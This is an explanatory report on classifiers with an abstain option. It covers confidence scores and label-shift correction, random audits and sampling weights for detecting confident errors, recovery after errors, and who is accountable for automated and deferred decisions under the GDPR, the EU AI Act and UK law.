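Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, looked for post-hoc scores that could be used to reject three kinds of error together: ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, mistakes on inputs that have changed in appearance, and answers to inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. They argue that a novelty detector alone isn't enough, because even a perfect one lets through mistakes on familiar inputs, and an imperfect one also rejects some familiar inputs that the classifier gets right.

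They propose two scores: the logit margin, introduced earlier, and the geometric margin, which first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the network's final layer:

dⱼ = zⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖

The score is the largest dⱼ minus the second largest. The division turns each logit into a distance, so a class doesn't get a higher score just because its weights are large. The builder needs access to the final layer to calculate the score.

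On ImageNet with the EVA network, these were the average error rates among the most trusted answers, at coverages up to 10%:

| Test images | Largest softmax probability | Logit margin | Geometric margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary and damaged | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary and from unknown classes | 13.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| All three | 5.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

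The advantage disappeared on two other tasks. With wildlife photographs that included new camera locations, the error rate was 1.4% for the softmax probability and 1.8% for both margins. With product reviews that included new customers, the error rate was between 1.8% and 1.9% for all three scores. Liang and colleagues compared only rankings and left the choice of threshold to future work. The logit margin also can't help the hospital's classifier, which has only two classes.

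### When the classes become more or less common

An outbreak makes a disease more common without changing what it looks like. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2018) gives the example of a classifier for a disease that affects 0.01% of people. During an outbreak, the classifier starts to classify 1% of patients as having the disease. This figure is hard to interpret because the classifier's probabilities are still based on the disease being very rare.

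If the new class proportions are known, the builder can correct the probabilities without retraining:

p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · π′(y) / π(y)

Here π(y) is the old share of class y and π′(y) is the new one. The corrected values are then rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the share of patients with a disease rises from 1% to 10%. A scan that had a 5% probability of disease under the old shares now has about a 37% probability. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the uncorrected system would clear this scan, but the corrected one would defer it.

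The usual procedure estimates the new class proportions from recent cases without labels. It starts from the old proportions, corrects the probabilities of all recent cases, averages them to get new proportions, and repeats until the proportions stop changing. Alexandari and colleagues then use the corrected probabilities to estimate how much a chosen measure, such as sensitivity at a fixed specificity, would improve if the system deferred a given set of cases. The system defers the set with the largest estimated improvement.

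The correction depends on the assumptions that the original probabilities are well calibrated and that each class looks the same as before. If the outbreak involves a new strain with different symptoms, the second assumption fails. Alexandari and colleagues also say that their method is not meant to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Even when the assumptions hold, the system may have to defer many more cases. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for 90% accuracy on a set of user requests, some outside the system's scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, accuracy on accepted requests fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the exact new proportions raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests with 86.7% accuracy, below the target.

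### Why a steady deferral rate is not proof of safety

The deferral rate is the easiest figure to monitor because it needs no labels, and it is very sensitive to some changes. If the hospital normally defers 3,000 of 10,000 scans a week, chance alone will rarely move that number by more than about 90, so a week with 3,200 deferrals is a clear sign that the scans or their scores have changed.

The deferral rate depends only on the inputs and the model, however, so it can miss changes that affect the error rate:

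| Change | Deferral rate | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images lower the scores | Rises | May stay the same |
| Unfamiliar images still get high scores | Steady or lower | Rise |
| Some cases become harder and others easier | May stay steady | Can rise |
| Doctors revise the definition of a disease, but the images stay the same | Steady | Rise |

The deferral rate cannot reveal the last change, because the same images produce the same scores whatever the correct answer now is. Lundström and Lindvall make the more general point that monitoring a model's outputs fails when performance changes but the distribution of outputs doesn't.

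A model's confidence can also stay high when the model has less information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that when researchers gave the model Gemini a third as many frames from each video, its confidence changed only modestly. Lehmann and colleagues conclude from their tests that a model's own confidence can't reveal a shift. But their main test of abstention took the most confident 90% of answers at each level of damage, so it measured how well confidence ranked the answers, not how many cases a fixed threshold would have deferred.

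Rabanser and Papernot recommend comparing the features of recent and older inputs with a statistical test. This can catch unfamiliar images that still get high scores, but not a change in how disease is defined. The deferral rate also doesn't measure how well people decide the deferred cases, which is why *READY or Not* (2026) argues that the rate can't establish whether a deployment is acceptable.

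### What goes wrong when only deferred cases get labels

Each human decision on a deferred case gives the organisation a label at no extra cost. These labels come only from cases on which the model was unsure, so they are not a representative sample for estimating the model's error rate or retraining it. In the hospital's ordinary week, the model's preferred answer is wrong on 660 of the 3,000 deferred scans, or 22%, while its error rate on all scans is 8%.

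The labels also give no information about the other 7,000 scans, and neither does a log of how often reviewers disagree with the model. After the scanner change, the reviewers might see nothing unusual in their own queue while confident errors doubled.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the general problem that arises when past decisions determine which cases have labels. Nobody can measure accuracy on the unlabelled cases, and a model trained on the labelled ones has to extrapolate to the rest. The labelled cases can also have the wrong mix of classes, since Pesenti and colleagues found too many rare-class cases in deferred queues. In the earlier example, where a disease affected 3% of patients but 15% of the queue, a model retrained on the queue would learn a prevalence five times too high.

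Filling the gap with the classifier's own answers is worse. If the hospital's database stores the classifier's "normal" in the same field as a radiologist's, the classifier appears to have made no errors on the scans it kept. A new model trained on those records will learn to repeat the 140 weekly errors. The database should record who or what made each decision.

### A random audit of accepted cases

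People can find the classifier's confident errors by checking a random sample of the cases it kept. If the hospital checks 350 of the 7,000 cases kept each week, or 5%, it will find about 7 errors when the error rate is 2% and about 14 when it is 4%.

The weekly error count varies by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for when to investigate. Suppose it investigates whenever the audit finds 14 or more errors. At the normal 2% rate, this happens in about 1.2% of weeks, or roughly once every year and a half. If the rate doubles to 4%, the audit has a 54% chance of triggering an investigation in the first week, 79% within two weeks and 90% within three. The average wait is just under two weeks, during which the classifier makes about 260 more errors than usual.

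A smaller increase takes longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 3%, the weekly rule has a 17% chance of detecting it each week. Combining four weeks of checks and setting the alarm at 41 or more errors in 1,400 raises that chance to 58%, with about the same false-alarm rate per test. An organisation that looks at a running total every day needs a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) cites several such tests, including one that allows for labels that arrive late.

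Counting errors separately for each scanner detects the problem even sooner. About 70 of the 350 audited scans come from the new machine. At a 2% error rate, five or more errors among them would occur by chance in 1.3% of weeks. At the actual rate of 12%, there is a 93% chance of finding at least five in the first week, while the overall count has a 54% chance of raising an alarm in that time. However, each extra group adds false alarms, and the hospital has to choose the right groups in advance. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that use one language model to grade another's output. A single monitor never detected a mild decline, even when it checked 30% of items against a trusted grader, but separate monitors for each topic did.

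That study also shows how to estimate the error rate more precisely from a small audit. An automatic check scores every item, and the trusted labels on the audited sample correct its bias. Suppose a second model marks 210 of the hospital's 7,000 automatic answers as wrong, or 3%. In the audited sample of 350, it marks 11 as wrong, while the radiologists find 14 errors. The corrected estimate is 3% plus 3/350, or about 3.9%. This is more precise than the audit alone if the second model usually agrees with the radiologists.

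*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a failure that is rarely detected without an audit. In the simulation, updates to products built on language models go straight to users if they do well in offline tests, and otherwise go through a trial with real users first. At some point the offline tests stop predicting real results, but only for the updates that skip the trial. Monitoring the ordinary trials detected this in 1.7% of runs. An audit that put a random 40% of the skipping updates through a trial anyway detected it in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 periods.

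The number of checks matters more than the percentage. A clinic that keeps 350 scans a week and audits 5% of them checks 17 or 18, so it needs 20 weeks to make as many checks as the hospital makes in one. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic. When 2.5% of outcomes had changed, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Auditors make mistakes too, and when the model's errors are rare, the auditors' mistakes can outnumber them. If radiologists misread 5% of the 350 audited scans, they will disagree with the classifier on about 24, and about 17 of those disagreements will be the radiologists' mistakes. A second radiologist should check the disagreements before anyone counts them as model errors. The first radiologist should read each scan without seeing the model's answer, because people tend to follow it. Mixing the audited scans into the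 deferred queue helps prevent this and gives reviewers the easier cases suggested earlier.

### Sampling weights

The audit makes it possible to combine all the labels without bias. Each labelled case counts as one divided by its probability of getting a label:

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ eᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the total number of cases, eᵢ is 1 if the model was wrong on labelled case i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the case got a label. People decide every deferred case, so each of those has a weight of 1. The hospital audits one in 20 accepted cases, so each audited case has a weight of 20.

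In an ordinary week the hospital has 3,350 labels, with 667 model errors among them. Dividing the errors by the labels gives an error rate of 19.9%. The weighted estimate is (660 + 7 × 20)/10,000, or 8%, which is correct. The weights can't correct the estimate if accepted cases have no chance of an audit, because πᵢ is then zero for those cases.

Weights also let the hospital check risky cases more often. Suppose it audits 280 of the 1,400 accepted scans from the new machine (one in 5) and 70 of the 5,600 from the old machines (one in 80). If it finds 34 errors among the new machine's scans and 1 among the others, the unweighted error rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is (34 × 5 + 1 × 80)/7,000, or about 3.6%. Each error found among the old machines' scans adds 80 to the estimated total, so no group's sample should be too small.

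Retraining uses the same weights, so each audited case counts 20 times as much as a deferred one. The weighted data then represent all the hospital's patients, but the few audited errors strongly influence the model.

### What to do after finding an error

The first step is to stop the error from recurring. Raising the threshold works if the errors have scores just above it. If their scores are very high, as they may be with the new scanner, raising the threshold mostly sends correct answers to review. The hospital can instead defer every scan from that machine, which adds 1,400 reviews a week and brings the error rate on the remaining automatic answers back to 2%. If nobody knows the cause, suspending automation is safest but would add 7,000 reviews a week.

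An audit corrects only the errors in its sample, so the hospital next has to find similar past cases. If the new scanner had been running for three weeks, the classifier would have kept 4,200 of its scans and got about 504 wrong. The audits would have found about 25 of these errors. The rest are easy to locate if the hospital has recorded the scanner, date, score and model version for each case. When the errors share no such label, staff can search for cases whose internal features are close to those of the known errors. Heng and Soh's distance score identifies likely mistakes in the same way.

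People then decide those cases again, starting with the ones where delay does the most harm, which for the hospital are the scans that the classifier cleared. One new reading may not be enough, because reviewers who err on 10% of scans would make 420 errors on the 4,200, compared with the classifier's 504. If a second reviewer decides the roughly 820 scans on which the first disagrees with the classifier, about 130 errors remain, assuming that everyone's mistakes are independent. Whether the hospital must also inform the patients is a question of accountability.

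Before automation resumes, the builder recalibrates by labelling a random sample of current cases, including those from the new machine, and setting the threshold again. Old held-out data won't work because they describe conditions that no longer exist. Priye and colleagues tested recalibration by turning some of a classifier's confident right answers into wrong ones while leaving the inputs unchanged. When they changed 5% of outcomes, fresh labels restored accuracy on accepted requests to 91.3%, but coverage fell to 51.7%. When they changed 10%, no threshold met the 90% target, so the system had to abstain on everything.

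Retraining is a last resort, for when the confidence score fails to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The builder can keep the model if the fresh labels show that some threshold still meets the target at a useful coverage. But if errors are as common among the most trusted answers as among the least trusted, no threshold will help, and the builder needs a new score or a new model.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a similar sequence on classifiers that screen for unsafe content. After each simulated shift, the system got an audit of 300 fresh labels and had up to four attempts to repair itself, without changing the classifier, before it had to escalate the problem. The repair succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes. Using as many labels as the data allowed raised that to 87, but no number of available labels was enough for the other 13. In one case where repair had failed, the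 system passed a new test in four of five runs after the classifier was fine-tuned and its error predictor refitted.

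## Who is accountable for automated and deferred decisions?

Correcting a wrong decision does not settle who should be accountable for it. In a system with an abstain option, the model decides the cases it keeps, a person decides the deferred ones, and the institution sets the rule for which cases are deferred. The institution's choice is easy to overlook because nobody makes it case by case, but it determines whether a person looks at a given case.

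### One refusal, two routes

Suppose a benefits office buys a classifier that predicts whether claimants qualify for housing support, and adds an abstain option. A woman who qualifies makes a claim, but the model predicts with 93% confidence that she does not qualify.

If the office has set its threshold at 0.9, the system keeps the case and sends a refusal that no caseworker has seen. If the threshold is 0.95, the case goes to a caseworker, who has a few minutes for it, sees the model's prediction and also refuses. The claimant gets the same letter either way, but the people involved had different kinds of control:

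| | The model refuses | The caseworker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer controlled | Training data, accuracy, calibration, and what the manual says about the model's limits | The same |
| Office controlled | The purchase, the threshold, the tests before launch and the audits after it | The same, plus the caseworker's training, workload and screen |
| Caseworker controlled | Nothing | The judgement, within the time and information the office allowed |

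The office can't call the automatic refusal unforeseeable. An organisation that lets its classifier decide 700 of 1,000 cases at a 2% error rate can expect about 14 wrong answers. It doesn't know which cases they will be, but it accepted that many errors when it chose the threshold. It can also expect errors from its caseworkers, so a wrong refusal doesn't by itself show that the caseworker was careless.

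The developer's share of responsibility depends largely on what it told the office. If the manual gave honest error rates and the office ignored them, the office bears most of the responsibility. If the developer overstated the model's accuracy, it shares the blame, although the office should have run its own tests. A consultant who built the wrapper is responsible for the choice of score and for the evidence behind the threshold. None of this relieves the office of its duties to the claimant. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has similarly warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

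### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice listed three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An institution may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

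The automatic refusal of housing support meets all three conditions. The caseworkers' reviews of other people's claims don't change this, because Article 22 applies to each decision about a person, not to the system as a whole. The office therefore needs one of the exceptions for every significant decision the classifier makes alone. It needs the exception in advance, because the Court reads the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

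The main benefit for the claimant is that she can ask for a person to review the refusal. She can also give her point of view, contest the decision and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the office relies on a national law that authorises automated decisions, that law must provide at least the same rights to human review and challenge.

Hospitals face a stricter rule because they use health data. A significant automatic decision based on such data requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. But a right to contest the decision rarely helps a patient whose scan the classifier has wrongly cleared, because a patient who gets good news is unlikely to challenge it.

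The SCHUFA case concerned a score that one organisation calculated and another used. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

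The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court ruled that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise neither organisation would have to explain the result. The agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had reached the score.

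When a classifier has an abstain option, a vendor often supplies the score while its customer sets the threshold. If the customer acts automatically on every score above the threshold, the score determines the outcome in those cases, and a vendor that calculates it from personal data may also be making automated decisions.

Deferring a case may not take it outside Article 22 either. If caseworkers almost always confirm the model's prediction, a court could conclude, as in SCHUFA, that the prediction is itself the decision, although that case involved two separate organisations. An office can check its records to see how often reviewers agree with the model. In the 1,000-case example, the model is wrong on 22% of deferred cases, so a reviewer who agrees with it on 99% of them is probably adding very little.

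The Court also interpreted "decision" broadly. A deferral that adds months of waiting might itself count as a decision if the delay does enough harm, but the ruling doesn't settle that.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), as well as decisions about public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*).

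Articles 14 and 26, the main rules on human oversight, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for Annex I systems. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Adding an abstain option to an old classifier could end this exemption because a system that used to advise caseworkers and now issues refusals by itself has arguably changed in design, even though the model is the same. Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties.

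The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
- monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
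- disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation;
- stop it.

The article doesn't require a person to check every answer, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to uses such as policing or border control where the law considers it disproportionate.

Article 14 protects people whose cases the classifier decides, because it covers the whole system. But reviewing deferred cases is probably not enough to satisfy it. Reviewers who see only those cases can't notice unexpected performance among the rest or reverse the classifier's answers there. The benefits office could fill much of this gap by auditing the cases the classifier decides and giving a named person the power to reverse its answers and suspend automatic decisions.

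The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Every claimant would get that notice, but the article doesn't require the office to tell them whether a person looked at their claim.

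Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. They argue that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address causes in a system's design and the context of its use. Context matters a good deal for deferral because the deployer decides how many cases reviewers get and how long they have for each.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear explanation of a decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A claimant could use it after an automatic refusal or after a caseworker's refusal that relied on the model. Patients usually could not use it, because it covers only Annex III systems and most medical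 AI comes under Annex I.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right in Article 86 before December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, in which the article falls under the general date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply to Annex III until December 2027. BEUC, a consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why an algorithm made it.

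### The UK since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

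A UK lender can now refuse loans automatically without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data. It must also tell applicants about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Significant automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive information still require explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with either a legal basis or a contract that makes the decision necessary.

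The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". As in the EU, human review of some applicants' cases doesn't count as involvement in the others. A lender would have a weak argument that people were involved in every case because they chose the threshold. People write the rules of every automated system, so almost no decision would count as automated if that were enough.

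Another part of the same Act supports a strict reading of the test. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which suggests that an opportunity to step in isn't enough. A reviewer's confirmation of the model's answer within seconds on a deferred case may therefore not count as meaningful involvement. The Act requires anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision is based on profiling.

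Ministers can make regulations that define meaningful involvement for particular kinds of case. The ICO opened a consultation on its guidance on AI and automated decisions in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described that guidance as forthcoming in mid-November. A statutory code on the same subject is also in preparation. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator has asked for evidence on logging and on who counts as the controller, the organisation legally responsible for personal data.

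### Does an abstain option improve accountability?

One argument for an abstain option is that it shows which decisions a person made. Without one, a person often sees the model's answer on every case and signs every decision. If a caseworker does this for 1,000 claims, each decision has a person's name on it, but nobody can tell which claims the caseworker thought about. With an abstain option, the records might show that the classifier alone decided 700 claims and a person decided 300. The office can then no longer pretend that someone considered every claim, and a claimant can find out whether anyone read hers.

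A court or an elected council can also ask who chose the threshold of 0.9, what tests supported that choice and how many wrongful refusals the office expected. If the council thinks that many refusals is too high, the office can raise the threshold the same day and use past scores to estimate how many extra reviews this will require. Telling caseworkers to treat the model's advice with care gives the office no comparable way to measure or adjust what happens.

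These advantages depend on someone being able to see the records. A threshold of 0.9 is hard to judge without the error rates at that threshold, and an office may disclose neither. The division of work between the classifier and people can also be explicit but still bad. Learning that nobody read her claim helps a claimant only if she can then get someone to read it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the operators of automated systems can absorb the blame for failures over which they had limited control, protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

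One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, which they had little practice doing in such conditions, and their mistakes led to the deaths of all 228 people on board. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, but Elish pointed out that automation also contributed, because it had left them out of practice and then disconnected in difficult conditions.

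An abstain option hands work to people in much the same way, though they usually have more time. It can also make reviewers look worse than they are. In the 1,000-case example, reviewers decide 300 cases and make 30 errors, while the classifier decides 700 and makes 14. The reviewers make 68% of the errors, and their 10% error rate is five times the classifier's. A manager who compared those rates might blame the reviewers, although the classifier would have made 66 errors on the same 300 cases.

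A defender of deferral can point out that the caseworker has more control than the pilots did, because she makes the decision herself instead of watching for a machine to fail. If she ignores a document in the file, she should answer for that. If reviewers had no responsibility at all, nobody would correct careless decisions.

That defence depends on the reviewers' working conditions. A reviewer with four minutes per case, no way to phone the claimant and no authority to disagree with the model has control in name only. The benefits office can reduce the unfairness by comparing reviewers with one another on similar deferred cases, and never with the classifier on easy ones. It can also let reviewers return cases they can't decide properly. Article 26 will help reviewers once it applies, because it requires that they have authority and support. Reviewers should never take the blame for cases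 the classifier decided without deferring, even if the office's publicity calls them "the human in the loop".

### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and found two main problems. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a person involved reassures the public without fixing the algorithm.

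Green proposed putting the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

Deferral avoids part of this criticism. Most of the policies Green examined rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, but a reviewer of deferred cases doesn't have to find errors in a long list of mostly correct answers. An agency can also measure beforehand how well its staff decide deferred cases, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. The results may be disappointing, since clinicians and volunteers in the experiments described earlier sometimes did worse when they saw a prediction or a notice of deferral.

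The concern about reassurance is harder to answer. It sounds comforting that a person decides the difficult cases, but no person decides the other 70%, and the office may still be wrong to use a model for this purpose. An abstain option can't make an illegitimate use of a model legitimate. For example, if the model uses where claimants live to predict which of them are dishonest, the main objection still applies when people decide the uncertain cases.

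If Green's procedure is too slow, and claimants meanwhile wait months for overworked caseworkers, that may justify a lighter procedure for a system that can only grant claims and sends every proposed refusal to a person. Delay is a weaker argument for automating refusals, because a mistaken refusal can make someone lose their home.

### How an outsider can check the model's confidence

An institution can also misuse the abstain option deliberately. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential Guardian* that an institution could create false uncertainty to stall applicants it disfavours. Outsiders who look only at accuracy might not notice, so an auditor also needs to check whether the model's reported confidence reflects its actual uncertainty. However, vendors often refuse to show anyone their models.

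Rabanser and colleagues' method lets the auditor run this check without seeing the model:

1. The auditor collects reference cases with known correct answers.
2. The institution makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which works like putting it in a sealed envelope. It can't swap the model later, and the auditor can't look inside.
3. The institution runs the model on the reference cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each one. This is a mathematical proof that the output came from the committed model, and it reveals nothing else about the model.
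4. The protocol sorts the cases into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers.
5. The auditor learns only whether every band is within an agreed tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 percentage points. If the model has about 60% confidence in 200 of the reference cases but gets 180 of them right, its accuracy in that band is 90%. The gap is 30 points, so the model fails. It is far less confident than its record justifies, and people whose cases fall in that band may be going to review without good reason.

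A failed check is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because models built in good faith are often badly calibrated. A check can also fail by chance. If the true accuracy in a band is 60%, the accuracy measured on a sample of 25 cases will be off by 10 points or more about 30% of the time. With 100 cases this happens about 5% of the time, so the auditor needs a fairly large sample in every band.

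Passing the check doesn't prove that the model treats everyone properly, either. Rabanser and colleagues warn that the reference cases must include enough of the people who might be affected, since the check can't detect a problem in a group it doesn't cover. Combining groups can also hide a problem. Suppose the model has 60% confidence in 400 cases, 100 from one group and 300 from another. If it is right on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, its overall accuracy is 60% and the band passes. The auditor should therefore repeat the check for each group. Letting the institution supply the reference cases is cheaper, but the auditor then has to trust that they are representative.

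The time and data needed for the proof limit the method to fairly small models for now. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for a small network that assessed loans, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a larger network that estimated age from photographs of faces, Rabanser and colleagues put the time at 333 seconds per image. A thousand images would take almost four days and require the two sides to exchange about 1.3 terabytes of data.

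The check also covers only the model's confidence. An institution whose model has accurate confidence scores could still set an unreasonable threshold or have reviewers handle certain people's cases last. An auditor needs the records of individual cases to detect either problem.

### What the record of a case should contain

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there work out why a case went the way it did. For the housing claim, with the threshold at 0.95, it might look like this:

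| Entry | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and score | "Does not qualify", 0.93 | Shows what the model contributed |
| Threshold and versions | 0.95; model 4.2, wrapper 1.3 | Lets an auditor repeat the routing |
| Reason for deferral | Score below threshold | Separates uncertainty from a listed category, an unfamiliar input or a random check |
| What the reviewer saw | Claim form and model's answer, but no payslips | Shows whether the reviewer could have got it right |
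| Time taken | 4 minutes, 31st case of the day | Shows whether the review was realistic |
| Decision | Refused by caseworker 17, with reasons | Identifies who decided and why |
| Route of appeal | Letter of 12 May; second caseworker; one month to appeal | Shows whether the claimant had a real chance to object |

Here the record suggests that the missing payslips caused the error. The office designed the screen that left them out, so it should correct the screen and check other claims for the same problem before it blames caseworker 17. If the office had recorded only the final decision, the caseworker would have seemed clearly at fault.

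A case that the classifier decides needs the same record, plus a statement that nobody reviewed it. The office should also keep the input data and the old versions of the model and wrapper so that an auditor can repeat a decision. It should log each change to the threshold separately, with the name of the person who approved it and the evidence they used.

The six-month retention period required by Article 26 will often be too short. A wrongly cleared cancer may take years to be discovered, and a benefits appeal can easily last longer than six months. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so the institution should base the period on how long errors usually take to emerge and how long claimants have to challenge them. Reviewers also have an interest in how the office uses these records. The records should show when reviewers are under pressure to decide quickly,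 but managers would add to that pressure if they used the time entries to push for faster decisions.

If the classifier refused a claim, the person hearing the appeal is the first to look at it, so the claimant should be able to appeal once more if that person also refuses. An appeal on a deferred claim should go to someone other than the original caseworker. In both cases, the person hearing the appeal should read the file and any new evidence before seeing the earlier answer, to limit automation bias.

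An appeal helps only people who suspect something went wrong. If one in five wrongly refused claimants appeals, four in five wrongful refusals stand. When an audit finds a batch of errors, the institution should therefore contact the people affected rather than wait for complaints. Article 26 requires deployers to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, but it doesn't mention telling the people who were harmed. Some other laws do, such as the duty of candour in England, which requires health services to tell patients about serious safety incidents in their care.
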